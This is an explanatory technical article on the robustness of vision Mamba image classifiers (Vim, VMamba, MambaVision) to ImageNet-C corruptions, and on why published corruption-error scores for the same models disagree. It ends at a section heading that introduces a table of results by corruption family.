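# How well vision Mamba models withstand image corruptions

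## What is a vision Mamba model, and why might its robustness differ from a transformer's?

A vision Mamba model is a neural network that recognises images by cutting them into small patches, putting the patches in a fixed order, and processing them one at a time, updating a stored state as it goes. The method comes from Mamba, a sequence model for text, audio and DNA that Gu and Dao (2023) proposed as a less computationally demanding alternative to the transformer. In January 2024 two groups adapted it to images, producing Vision Mamba (usually shortened to Vim) and VMamba. MambaVision, which combines the method with parts of a transformer, followed in July.

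Vision transformers pass information between patches by attention, which compares every patch directly with every other patch. Researchers have often found transformers robust, meaning that they lose relatively little accuracy when noise, blur, fog or heavy compression degrades a picture, and some have attributed this to attention. A vision Mamba model replaces attention with a scan. It is unclear in advance whether the model remains as robust, whether the scan adds weaknesses of its own, and which parts of the network make it more or less robust.

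### How patches exchange information

Most current image classifiers are stacks of similar blocks. One operation in a block processes each patch separately, usually with a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Another operation, the token mixer, passes information between patches, which are usually called tokens once the network has turned them into vectors. Attention, convolution and the scan are all token mixers.

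An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each patch. It scores the relevance of patch B to patch A by taking the dot product of A's query and B's key, turns A's scores into weights that sum to one, and gives A the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key vector. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches has 196 patches and therefore 38,416 scores. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of patches, so attention requires a lot of computation on large images.

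A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights across the image and combines each position with its near neighbours, so distant parts of the image influence each other only after several layers. The weights are the same at every position and do not depend on what the image shows. *Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the main difference from attention, which gives each patch a context that depends on the data.

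A scan visits the patches in sequence. Each patch receives context from earlier patches only through a compressed hidden state (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024, *VMamba*), so it gets only what that state still holds when the scan arrives. The computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, and this efficiency was the main reason for bringing Mamba to images. On pictures of 1248 by 1248 pixels, Zhu and colleagues found that their model ran 2.8 times as fast as a comparable transformer and used 86.8% less GPU memory.

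### The recurrence and the selective scan

The scan is a state-space model, a sequence model that updates a hidden state at each step and reads its output from that state. Its starting point is a pair of equations in continuous time, h′(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t) and y(t) = Ch(t), where x is the input, h the state and y the output. A sequence of patches has discrete steps, so the model converts A and B with a step size Δ:

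Ā = exp(ΔA)  and  B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I) · ΔB

This conversion, the zero-order hold, treats the input as constant for the length of one step. It leads to the recurrence that the model actually computes:

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ  and  yₜ = Chₜ

Ā sets how much of the old state carries over at each step, B̄ sets how strongly the new patch affects the state, and C sets how the model computes its output from the state. The model runs a separate recurrence for each channel of the patch vector, each with a state of N numbers. In the usual implementation, A is diagonal with negative entries, so every diagonal entry of Ā lies between 0 and 1 and old content fades with each step.

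State-space models before Mamba kept Δ, A, B and C fixed for the whole sequence. This made the recurrence equivalent to one long convolution, which treats every input alike. Gu and Dao made Δ, B and C functions of the current input. They left A fixed because it acts only through exp(ΔA), which already changes with Δ. The resulting recurrence, called the selective scan, can't be computed as a convolution, so Gu and Dao wrote a fast GPU routine to compute it directly. They tested it on a task in which a model must copy certain tokens and skip irrelevant ones scattered at random between them. Replacing the fixed recurrence with the selective one in an otherwise unchanged network raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%.

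A special case makes the behaviour easy to see. Let the state be a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1, and let the model compute Δ as softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), where z is a linear function of the input. Then Ā = exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + eᶻ) and B̄ = 1 − exp(−Δ). Writing g for the sigmoid of z, the recurrence becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

which is the gate of a classical recurrent network. A large Δ pushes g towards 1: the new patch overwrites the state. A small Δ pushes g towards 0, and the state passes the patch unchanged.

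Unrolling the general recurrence shows how this differs from attention. The contribution of patch s to the output at a later patch t is

Cₜ (Āₜ Āₜ₋₁ … Āₛ₊₁) B̄ₛ xₛ

C corresponds roughly to the query in attention and B to the key. *VMamba* works out this correspondence in full. The product in the middle has no counterpart in attention. It contains one factor for every patch after s up to and including t, and each factor depends on the content of its patch. In attention, the weight between two patches depends on other patches only through the normalisation that makes the weights sum to one.

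Suppose, for illustration, that ten patches follow patch s on the path and that each has a gate of 0.1. The state then retains 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of what patch s contributed. If damage to one of the ten raises its gate to 0.9, the share drops to 4%. If the damage instead lowers that gate to zero, the share rises to 39% and the damaged patch adds nothing to the state. A damaged patch can therefore erase most of the state's earlier content or leave it intact, depending on how the trained network sets Δ for content that was absent from its training data.

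Distance along the scan path also matters, even on clean images. *2DMamba* (2024) gives the example of a three-by-three grid scanned row by row. When the scan reaches the last patch, it has multiplied the first patch's contribution by Ā eight times, although the two patches are only four steps apart on the grid.

### Vim, VMamba and MambaVision

An image has no natural reading order, and a single scan would give the first patch no information about the rest. The three models handle this differently.

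Vim stays close to the original vision transformer. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, is plain, meaning that it keeps one patch resolution throughout. Zhu and colleagues cut the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, add a position embedding to each to record where it came from, and insert a learnable "class token" whose final value decides the classification. Each of the 24 blocks scans the sequence forwards and backwards with separate values of B, C and Δ, multiplies both results by a gate computed from the input, and adds them. The state holds 16 numbers per channel. In an update to their code, Zhu and colleagues report better results with the class token in the middle of the sequence. There, the forward scan carries information to it from the first half of the image and the backward scan from the second half, so no patch is more than about a hundred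 steps away.

VMamba is a hierarchical backbone that lowers the resolution in stages. For a 224-pixel image, its feature map shrinks from 56 by 56 in the first stage to 7 by 7 in the last, so a single scan covers 3,136 positions at the start and 49 at the end. VMamba uses no position embeddings. Its token mixer, SS2D, reads the map along four paths (by rows from the top left, by columns, and both in reverse), runs a separate selective scan on each, and merges the four outputs back into a map.

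The number of scan paths can affect robustness. In Vim, only one of the two scans carries information from a given patch to another, and it always passes through the same intermediate patches. VMamba has two such routes, one by rows and one by columns, which mostly pass through different patches, so damage that blocks one may leave the other open. *Can Graphs Help Vision SSMs See Better?* (2026) lists many other scan orders tried in later designs, including continuous, windowed and space-filling paths.

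Besides the scan, each VMamba block mixes tokens with a small depthwise convolution, which filters every channel separately over a three-by-three neighbourhood. *VMamba* reports that without this convolution, clean accuracy (the share of undamaged test images for which the top guess is right) was 80.9% with a single scan path and 82.3% with four. With the convolution, the gap shrank to 0.3 percentage points, 82.3% against 82.6%. The convolution evidently supplies much of the two-dimensional information that a single path loses, and it could well matter for corrupted images too.

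*MambaVision* (Hatamizadeh and Kautz, 2024) presents a hybrid backbone that combines scans with attention. The first two of its four stages use ordinary convolutional blocks. In each of the last two stages, the first half of the layers use a scan mixer and the second half use attention. The scan mixer makes a single pass in one direction. The designers added a parallel branch, with a convolution but no scan, to make up for content lost through the sequential processing, and the layer joins the two outputs. The attention works within windows of 14 by 14 positions in stage three and 7 by 7 in stage four. At the standard image size, these windows cover the whole feature map, so both stages end with full attention. A good robustness score for this model is therefore weak evidence about scanning alone.

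### Two versions of VMamba

The robustness studies did not all test the same version of VMamba. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the network during 2024 and released the weights of the new version, v2, in their code repository on 26 May. The first version, v0, is evidently what the current paper calls "Vanilla-VMamba". Both come in tiny, small and base sizes (T, S and B). The T models compare as follows.

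| | v0 (Vanilla-VMamba-T) | v2 (VMamba-T) |
|---|---|---|
| State numbers per channel | 16 | 1 |
| Channel expansion before the scan | 2× | 1× |
| Multiplicative gating branch | yes | no |
| MLP after the scan | no | yes |
| Blocks in the four stages | 2, 2, 9, 2 | 2, 2, 8, 2 |
| First layer | one 4×4 convolution | two 3×3 convolutions |
| Parameters | 22.9 million | 30.2 million |
| Clean accuracy | 82.2% | 82.6% |

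Most of these changes were meant to increase speed. The changes in the first two rows of the table make each scan's state 32 times smaller in v2-T than in v0-T. The S and B sizes keep the 2× expansion, so their state shrinks by a factor of 16. Accuracy on clean images did not fall, and in a separate test, increasing the state from one number per channel to four changed it by only 0.02 points. A smaller state might still reduce accuracy on corrupted images, since it has less room for redundant evidence. The added MLPs and the different first layer could also affect robustness, independently of the scan.

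*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) reports testing VMamba v2 and MambaVision. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) doesn't name a version, but it almost certainly tested v0, because its clean accuracies match Vanilla-VMamba's at all three sizes (82.2% for T, 83.5% for S and 83.7% for the better of two B models). Where the two studies disagree, the difference in version is one possible reason.

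### The comparison models and ImageNet-C

Four other model families serve as baselines. ViT, the original vision transformer, applies a nearly standard transformer to a sequence of image patches. DeiT keeps that design but can be trained without a very large dataset, using a method that includes distillation from a teacher network. Swin is a hierarchical transformer that restricts attention to local windows and shifts them from layer to layer so that information can pass between them. ConvNeXt is a purely convolutional network that updates the older ResNet with wider layers, larger filters and the type of normalisation that transformers use.

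The choice of models to compare matters because they can differ in more than the token mixer. Vim is built like DeiT, and Zhu and colleagues matched its sizes to DeiT's. VMamba shares its staged layout with Swin and ConvNeXt, and its training settings come largely from Swin. VMamba and ViT differ in layout as well as token mixer. Even the better pairings are only approximate, because the T, S and B sizes differ in parameter count between families.

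The main test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
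- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 standard types comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of every image. Four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed saturation) are meant for tuning a method before the final test. Some studies include them anyway. Du and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both describe ImageNet-C as 19 distortions in five categories, which fits the 15 standard types plus the four extras as a separate category. The usual summary score, mean corruption error, divides a model's errors by those of a reference model before averaging.

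These are everyday defects, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the change that will most harm a particular model. A network can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that relative robustness to corruption had hardly changed between AlexNet, from 2012, and the far more accurate ResNets, so higher accuracy on clean images does not guarantee that a model loses less accuracy when images are corrupted.

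### What to expect from a scan

Before vision Mamba models existed, researchers already disagreed about whether attention makes a network robust. Early comparisons tended to favour transformers over convolutional networks, but they often set a transformer with a modern training recipe against a ResNet with an old one. In *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei, Yuille and Xie found that a convolutional network trained with the transformer's recipe withstood adversarial attacks equally well. The transformer still did better on images from outside the training distribution, and their ablation experiments linked this lead to its attention-like architecture. But a year later, in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai, Zhou and Xie built convolutional networks without attention that were at least as robust as transformers. They did this by cutting the input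 into patches, enlarging the filters and removing some activation and normalisation layers. If attention was never the main source of robustness, vision Mamba models may lose little robustness by doing without it.

Like attention, a scan can draw on the whole image and weights its inputs by their content. People have linked both properties to robustness, so there is reason to expect a scan to do well. The *VMamba* team measured which input pixels affect a central output position. Among the networks they examined, the response spread over the entire image only for two Mamba models, Vim and VMamba, and two transformers, DeiT and HiViT. The scan can also ignore an input by shrinking Δ, and Gu and Dao present filtering out irrelevant noise as a main benefit of selection. Malik and colleagues likewise suggest that selectively adjusting interactions between states could be crucial for resilience.

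That argument conflates two kinds of noise. In the copying task, the irrelevant tokens were separate items in the sequence, and training rewarded the model for skipping them. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C covers every patch, so the model has no clean patches to select. Standard ImageNet training also doesn't reward a network for shrinking Δ on grainy input. Selection seems more likely to help when damage is confined to part of the image, such as an area of frost or spatter, but the network would still have to generalise to defects it hasn't seen in training.

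Du and colleagues give two reasons why a vision Mamba model might be less robust than a transformer. The state at each step depends on the patches before it, so damage at one point can affect everything after it. They also argue that small errors at each step will add up until the result drifts away from the correct one. In a transformer, a damaged patch still feeds bad values into attention's average, but information can pass between two undamaged patches without going through the damaged one.

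The worry about a broken chain follows from the product of Ā factors, but the worry about accumulating errors is less well supported. In the simple gated form, the state is a weighted average of the inputs, with weights that sum to at most one. If the gates stay fixed, the error in the state cannot exceed the largest error in any input, and independent errors partly cancel, much as they do in attention. Old errors also fade along with old content. Errors could grow as Du and colleagues describe if the corruption disturbed the gates by changing Δ, or if it built up over the network's layers, which can happen in any architecture.

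Robustness therefore depends heavily on how a given corruption changes Δ, which can't be determined from the equations. But they do give reason to expect that the type of damage matters. Mild noise over the whole image leaves the chain intact and tests how steady the gates are. Blanking out whole patches tests the chain itself, and shuffling patches tests whether the model depends on neighbouring patches arriving one after another.

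Comparing finished models only partly answers these questions. VMamba differs from Swin in its convolutions and first layers as well as its token mixer, and half the layers in MambaVision's last two stages are attention. If either model were more robust than a transformer, that would show the advantage of its whole design, but the scan might have contributed nothing to it.

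## How is corruption error calculated, and why do published scores for the same model disagree?

Du and colleagues give VMamba-T a mean corruption error of 40.0 on ImageNet-C, while Malik and colleagues give it 65.05 (lower is better). Most of this gap comes from how each group turned error rates into a score. The two groups evidently also tested different versions of VMamba, but that can't be the main reason, because their scores for Swin-T, 45.9 and 77.86, are even further apart.

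### The standard formulas

Hendrycks and Dietterich start from the top-1 error rate, the share of images for which a model's first guess is wrong. Let Eₛ(c) be the tested model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s, and let Rₛ(c) be the error rate of a reference model on the same images. The corruption error (CE) for that type is

CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ Eₛ(c) / Σₛ Rₛ(c)

where the sums run over the five severities. Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 standard types. The usual reference is AlexNet, which therefore scores 100. A model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on every type scores 50. An mCE of 50 does not mean that the model is wrong on half the images.

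Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to make easy and hard corruptions comparable. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise, but only 56.5% of those with changed brightness.

A model can achieve a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, clean ones included. To isolate the damage done by corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative CE, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images, E₀ or R₀:

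Relative CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ (Eₛ(c) − E₀) / Σₛ (Rₛ(c) − R₀)

Relative mCE is also an average over the corruption types. A model can do better than AlexNet on one measure and worse on the other. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, so it makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but by the relative measure it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption.

The following example uses invented error rates for two models, X and Y, on two corruption types, averaged over the severities.

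| | Model X | Model Y | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 20% | 30% | 40% | – |
| Error on noise | 60% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Error on fog | 25% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Average corrupted error | 42.5% | 42.5% | 65% | 45% |
| mCE, divided by A | 62.5 | 66.3 | 100 | – |
| Relative mCE, divided by A | 75 | 50 | 100 | – |
| mCE, divided by B | 100 | 97.5 | – | 100 |

Against reference A, model X has a CE of 60/80 = 75% on noise and 25/50 = 50% on fog, for an mCE of 62.5%. Its relative CEs are (60 − 20)/(80 − 40) = 100% and (25 − 20)/(50 − 40) = 50%, for a relative mCE of 75%. X has the better mCE, but Y has the better relative mCE. The two models have the same average corrupted error, which is the error rate before dividing by A's.

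Reference B has low error on noise, so dividing by its errors gives noise more weight and puts Y ahead on mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline works, even one that is always wrong. That is true as long as everyone uses the same one, but the choice can still determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

### Du and colleagues probably report plain error rates

Du and colleagues label their ImageNet-C column mCE but give no formula and name no reference model. Their scores are too low to have been divided by AlexNet's errors. They report 41.2 for DeiT-S, whereas *Vision-LSTM* (2024), which states that it uses AlexNet as the baseline, reports 54.4. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives DeiT-S an mCE of 54.60 and a mean accuracy of 57.20%, which corresponds to an average error of 42.8%. Du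 and colleagues' 41.2 is close to this error rate and far from both mCE scores. Swin-T follows the same pattern.

| Model | Du and colleagues, labelled mCE | Tian and colleagues, mCE | Tian and colleagues, average error | Malik and colleagues, mCE against ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 41.2 | 54.60 | 42.80% | – |
| Swin-T | 45.9 | 61.96 | 48.41% | 77.86 |
| VMamba-T | 40.0 | – | – | 65.05 |

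Du et al. and Tian et al. both tested the tiny, small and base sizes of DeiT and Swin. For all six models, Du et al.'s figure is 0.74 to 0.76 times Tian et al.'s mCE. The ratio is also about 0.76 for the two Vim models in *Vision-LSTM*.

A different reference model can't explain such a steady ratio. Its error rate would have to be about a third higher than AlexNet's. AlexNet misclassifies 78.9% of the images on average over the 15 corruption types, so the reference model would have to misclassify about 105% of them. The closest possible case is a reference model that is always wrong, and dividing by its 100% error rate leaves the plain error rate unchanged.

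A small difference remains, with Du and colleagues reporting 41.2 for DeiT-S and 45.9 for Swin-T, and Tian and colleagues reporting 42.8 and 48.4. This is probably because Du and colleagues evidently included the four extra corruption types. If Tian and colleagues averaged only the standard types, error rates on the extras of about 35% for DeiT-S and 37% for Swin-T would explain the difference. Those rates are plausible, since AlexNet also makes fewer errors on the extras (75.2% on average) than on the standard types.

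The column therefore most likely shows average error across 19 types of corruption. If this well-supported inference is correct, VMamba-T misclassified 40.0% of the corrupted images, while Swin-T misclassified 45.9%, up from 18.8% of clean images.

### Malik and colleagues divide by ResNet-50

Malik and colleagues do calculate a ratio, but they use ResNet-50 as the reference instead of AlexNet. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet, so every other model's score goes up. According to the figures in Hendrycks and Dietterich, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of corrupted images on average. Suppose another model misclassifies 45% of them, with its errors spread over the corruption types in the same proportions as the reference's. It would score 45 as a plain error rate, about 57 against AlexNet and about 74 against ResNet-50.

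Some of the study's labels could mislead readers. The main text says the scores are normalised by ResNet-50's "standard accuracy", but the detailed table gives ResNet-50 a score of 100 on every corruption type, which is consistent with dividing each score by ResNet-50's error on that type. The appendix calls the results "relative corruption error", but they appear to be ordinary CEs, with no subtraction of clean error.

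In the main results table, the headings for mCE and for average accuracy on four other datasets are evidently swapped. The 37.32 listed as VMamba-T's mCE is its average accuracy, in per cent, on datasets that include sketches and artistic renditions. It could be mistaken for an mCE because it is close to the 40.0 from Du and colleagues. The detailed tables in the appendix label both measures correctly.

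The reference error for the contrast corruption also looks unusually low. ViT-T, the smallest vision transformer in the comparison, has a CE of 426.29 on this corruption. Since ViT-T can't be wrong on more than 100% of the images, ResNet-50 must have been wrong on at most 23.5% of them. Based on the figures in Hendrycks and Dietterich, ResNet-50's error on this corruption is about 61%. The later study may have used easier images, a better-trained ResNet-50 or a milder form of the corruption.

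A corruption type with a small denominator has a large influence on the average. If the contrast corruption were left out, ViT-T's mCE would be 138.6 instead of 153.7.

### Fifteen or nineteen corruption types

Malik and colleagues also average over 19 corruption types. Recalculating their scores with the standard 15 raises VMamba-T from 65.05 to 67.6 and Swin-T from 77.86 to 81.3. These changes are small compared with the effect of the reference model, but as large as many differences between models that researchers treat as meaningful.

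*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues more generally that the quality of a robustness estimate depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. It calls two corruptions overlapping when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. Two of the extra types, Gaussian blur and speckle noise, closely resemble types in the standard set, so including them gives blur and noise more weight. VMamba-T, for example, has a CE of 88.91 on Gaussian blur and 84.96 on defocus blur.

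Conventions can vary even within one study. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) reports mean accuracy over 19 corruption types at the highest severity only, but mCE over 15 types at all severities, so the two results are not interchangeable.

### The effect of testing on selected images

For ImageNet-C, Malik and colleagues used 5,000 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. A random sample of that size would be large enough for most purposes, because with accuracy near 76%, chance would rarely move the result by more than two percentage points.

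The 5,000 images in Malik and colleagues' patch-removal tests were evidently not a random sample. ResNet-50 classifies 96.70% of them correctly before any patches are removed, compared with 76.1% of the full validation set in Hendrycks and Dietterich. For the choice of images, Malik and colleagues cite *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which took five from each of the 1,000 classes. Balancing the classes can't explain the higher accuracy, because the full set is balanced too. The selection must have favoured images that at least some of the models already classified correctly.

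The ImageNet-C scores also come from 5,000 images, but it isn't clear whether they are the same ones. ResNet-50's low error on contrast could mean that the images are an easy selection or that the ResNet-50 was better trained. The clean accuracies reported with the ImageNet-C scores are ordinary, such as 82.28% for VMamba-T, so they must come from the full set or a representative sample. If the corruption errors come from an easier subset, subtracting the clean error rates from them would give a misleading estimate of the damage done by corruption.

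Selecting images changes the CE ratios as well as the error rates, and the ratios can rise or fall. If the reference model is wrong on 60 of 100 corrupted images and the tested model on 45, the CE is 75. Removing 20 images that both models get wrong leaves 40 errors against 25, and the CE falls to 62.5. If the reference model gets all 20 removed images wrong but the tested model gets only half of them wrong, 40 errors remain against 35, and the CE rises to 87.5. Keeping only images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly when clean would therefore tend to lower its own error the most and make the other models look worse. Keeping images that several models classify correctly could have the opposite effect.

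The corrupted images may also differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved theirs as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The code released by Malik and colleagues can instead generate corruptions during evaluation, which avoids the extra compression and may produce different random noise.

### Which comparisons are valid

Models in the same table are normally tested on the same images and corruption types and scored against the same reference, so their ranking is informative. The ranking of models with close scores can still depend on which reference is used. The averages also need checking, because those that Malik and colleagues report for MambaVision do not match the individual scores listed above them.

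Papers also measure the differences between models in different units. VMamba-T leads Swin-T by 5.9 points in Du and colleagues and by 12.8 in the other study. If the column in Du and colleagues does show plain error rates, the 5.9 means 5.9 fewer errors per 100 corrupted images. The 12.8 is an average of percentages of ResNet-50's errors, so the two figures don't show that the newer version of VMamba doubled its lead.

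Scores also can't be reliably converted from one scale to the other. The table from Malik and colleagues sets ResNet-50 to 100 throughout and omits its actual error rates, so readers can't calculate the other models' error rates. The order of models can also change. Swin-B scores slightly better than Swin-S in the results from Du and colleagues and from Tian and colleagues, but slightly worse in those from Malik and colleagues.

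Scores from different papers are most comparable when the papers all use AlexNet as the reference and test the standard 15 corruption types on the full validation set. Even then, a small gap is weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. Tian and colleagues and *Vision-LSTM* report scores within 0.2 points of each other for DeiT-S and DeiT-B, but their scores for DeiT-T, 71.13 and 69.7, differ by 1.4.

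## Do VMamba and MambaVision make fewer errors than Swin and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C?

VMamba makes fewer errors than Swin on corrupted images at every model size in both studies that compare them. Its advantage over ConvNeXt is less certain, because only Malik and colleagues compared the two directly, and at the tiny and base sizes nearly all of VMamba's lead comes from images corrupted with fog or frost. MambaVision makes more errors than ConvNeXt at every size, although its published averages suggest the opposite. It does poorly on noise but about as well as VMamba on the other types of corruption.

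### VMamba against Swin and DeiT

Du and colleagues treat Swin as VMamba's main rival. They had found that adversarial images made to fool Swin fooled VMamba more often than those made to fool other transformers, and they concluded that the two hierarchical networks extract similar features. The table below shows their results for VMamba, Swin and the two larger DeiT models, including the error on clean images. Their ImageNet-C scores are most likely plain error rates and are presented that way here. VMamba-B* is a second set of weights for the base size.

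| Model | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 17.8 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| Swin-T | 18.8 | 45.9 | 27.1 |
| DeiT-S | 20.2 | 41.2 | 21.0 |
| VMamba-S | 16.5 | 35.5 | 19.0 |
| Swin-S | 16.8 | 41.0 | 24.2 |
| VMamba-B | 16.8 | 35.7 | 18.9 |
| VMamba-B* | 16.3 | 35.0 | 18.7 |
| Swin-B | 16.5 | 40.2 | 23.7 |
| DeiT-B | 18.2 | 36.7 | 18.5 |

VMamba's lead over Swin is much larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. It grows from 1.0 to 5.9 points for the tiny models and from 0.3 to 5.5 points for the small ones. VMamba-B's error is slightly higher than Swin-B's on clean images but 4.5 points lower on corrupted ones, so better general accuracy can't explain the lead.

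After subtracting clean error, VMamba's lead over Swin in Du and colleagues' results on common corruptions is 4.9 points at the tiny size, 5.2 at the small size and 4.8 at the base size (5.0 with the B* weights). These results don't support their conclusion that VMamba scales poorly on common corruptions, meaning that its advantage fades as the models grow. The conclusion does fit their results on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, where a lead of 5.8 points over Swin-T shrinks to 0.1 over Swin-S.

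VMamba appears to scale poorly on ImageNet-C because Du and colleagues change the model they compare it with. They compare VMamba-T and VMamba-S with Swin, but they compare the base models with DeiT-B, the best transformer of that size. VMamba-B beats DeiT-B by only 1.0 point and VMamba-B* by 1.7.

That margin was already narrow for smaller models, where VMamba-T beats DeiT-S by 1.2 points. The two are close in size despite their labels, since DeiT-S has about 22 million parameters and the VMamba-T that Du and colleagues evidently tested has 22.9 million. So VMamba has a small lead over DeiT and a large one over Swin, and neither lead changes much with model size.

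VMamba's error plateaus between the small and base sizes, going from 35.5% to 35.7%, or to 35.0% with the better weights. Swin improves by only 0.8 points over the same step. DeiT improves by 4.5 points, but its parameter count roughly quadruples, while Swin's less than doubles.

The DeiT results also weaken the case for crediting VMamba's lead over Swin to scanning. DeiT-B makes more errors than VMamba-B on clean images, but corruption adds slightly fewer. It keeps 77.4% of its clean accuracy, against 77.3% for VMamba-B and 77.7% for VMamba-B*. Since DeiT also uses attention, some other feature of Swin probably accounts for much of its deficit.

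### Adding ConvNeXt to the comparison

Du and colleagues didn't test ConvNeXt, but Malik and colleagues tested it along with MambaVision and the newer version of VMamba. Their scores are mCEs relative to ResNet-50, so they are on a different scale from those in the table above. The appendix gives scores for each of 19 corruption types.

The averages of those 19 scores match the published mCEs, apart from rounding, for VMamba, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT at all three sizes, but none of the averages match for MambaVision.

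| Model family | T | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 65.05 | 53.08 | 53.76 |
| ConvNeXt | 67.55 | 59.52 | 56.92 |
| Swin | 77.86 | 63.04 | 64.98 |
| MambaVision, as published | 66.58 | 50.50 | 49.61 |
| MambaVision, recalculated | 73.52 | 67.25 | 60.44 |
| ViT | 153.7 | 79.28 | 42.26 |

VMamba has a lower mCE than ConvNeXt and Swin at every size. Counting only the 15 standard corruption types doesn't change the order of the four hierarchical families at any size, provided that MambaVision's recalculated scores are used. The four families also have similar parameter counts, with about 28 to 32 million for each tiny model, for example.

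VMamba's lower mCE may again only reflect higher accuracy on all images. We can't subtract clean error from mCE because mCE scores can't be converted into error rates, but we can compare the percentage by which VMamba reduces clean errors with the percentage by which it reduces mCE.

| Comparison | Reduction in clean errors | Reduction in mCE |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T and Swin-T | 7% | 16% |
| VMamba-S and Swin-S | 3% | 16% |
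| VMamba-B and Swin-B | 4% | 17% |
| VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T | 2% | 4% |
| VMamba-S and ConvNeXt-S | 4% | 11% |
| VMamba-B and ConvNeXt-B | 0% | 6% |

At every size, VMamba's error reduction relative to Swin is more than twice as large on corrupted images as on clean ones. Du and colleagues report that VMamba's error on corrupted images is 11 to 13% lower than Swin's. The two studies evidently tested different versions of VMamba and scored them differently, so their agreement makes the advantage over Swin fairly credible.

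VMamba's advantage over ConvNeXt is smaller and less consistent across model sizes. At the tiny size, VMamba is barely more robust, and it is also slightly more accurate on clean images. The gap is larger between the small models. VMamba-B and ConvNeXt-B give the fairest comparison because their clean accuracies are nearly identical, at 83.76% and 83.75%, and VMamba-B's mCE is 3.2 points lower.

The newer VMamba also stops improving after the small size, with an mCE of 53.08 for S and 53.76 for B. Here the cause is noise. VMamba-B makes 37% more errors than VMamba-S on Gaussian noise and 33% more on shot noise. Without the four kinds of noise, VMamba-B does better, averaging 56.2 against 57.9 for VMamba-S. Swin also does not improve from S to B, whereas ConvNeXt's mCE falls by 2.6 points.

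ViT-B has the lowest score, 42.26, well below that of any VMamba model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled images, before fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 classes. ViT-B is therefore a poor comparison for models trained only on the standard set.

The smaller ViTs may also have been pretrained on extra data. The ViT-S in this study classifies 81.40% of clean images correctly, compared with 74.7% for the one tested by Du and colleagues, and extra pretraining data could well explain the gap. If so, pretraining is not enough to make a vision transformer robust, because ViT-S has an mCE of 79.28.

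### The error in MambaVision's averages

Malik and colleagues say that MambaVision-S performs significantly better than the other small models. Its published mean corruption error (mCE) of 50.50 supports this, but its 19 scores in the appendix average 67.25. By that average, MambaVision-S does worse than VMamba-S, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S, and better only than ViT-S. The version published at a CVPR 2025 workshop repeats both the 50.50 figure and the claim.

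The other two MambaVision sizes also drop in the ranking. MambaVision-T falls from second to third among the tiny models, behind ConvNeXt-T. MambaVision-B appears to beat VMamba-B by about four points in the published table but trails it by almost seven after recalculation. It also falls behind ConvNeXt-B but stays ahead of Swin-B.

The tiny model's published mCE of 66.58 probably leaves out the rows for Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, which include its worst results. It exactly matches the average of the model's other 15 scores. Leaving out the same rows would give 59.93 for MambaVision-S and 54.64 for MambaVision-B, but the published figures are 50.50 and 49.61, so those two errors must have another source.

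The averages may also be right and some of the individual scores wrong. For MambaVision-S, mistakes in the noise scores alone could not explain the difference. If its other 15 scores are correct, its four noise scores would have to average about 15 to give an mCE of 50.50, but the lowest noise score of any model in the table is 26.89, from ViT-B. Several other rows would also have to be wrong, so an error in the average is the simpler explanation.

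It also seems unlikely that Malik and colleagues made a general error in running MambaVision. They measured accuracies of 82.10%, 83.22% and 83.96% on clean images. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports 82.19%, 83.25% and 84.13% from a separate evaluation on all 50,000 validation images. Wrongly loaded weights or badly prepared images would probably have caused a larger gap. A problem limited to the noisy images is still possible, and an independent run of MambaVision on ImageNet-C would be the best check.

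### Results by type of corruption

Grouping the standard 15 corruption types into their four families shows where the models differ. Each score below is the average of the corruption errors in one family, so lower is better, and ResNet-50 again scores 100.

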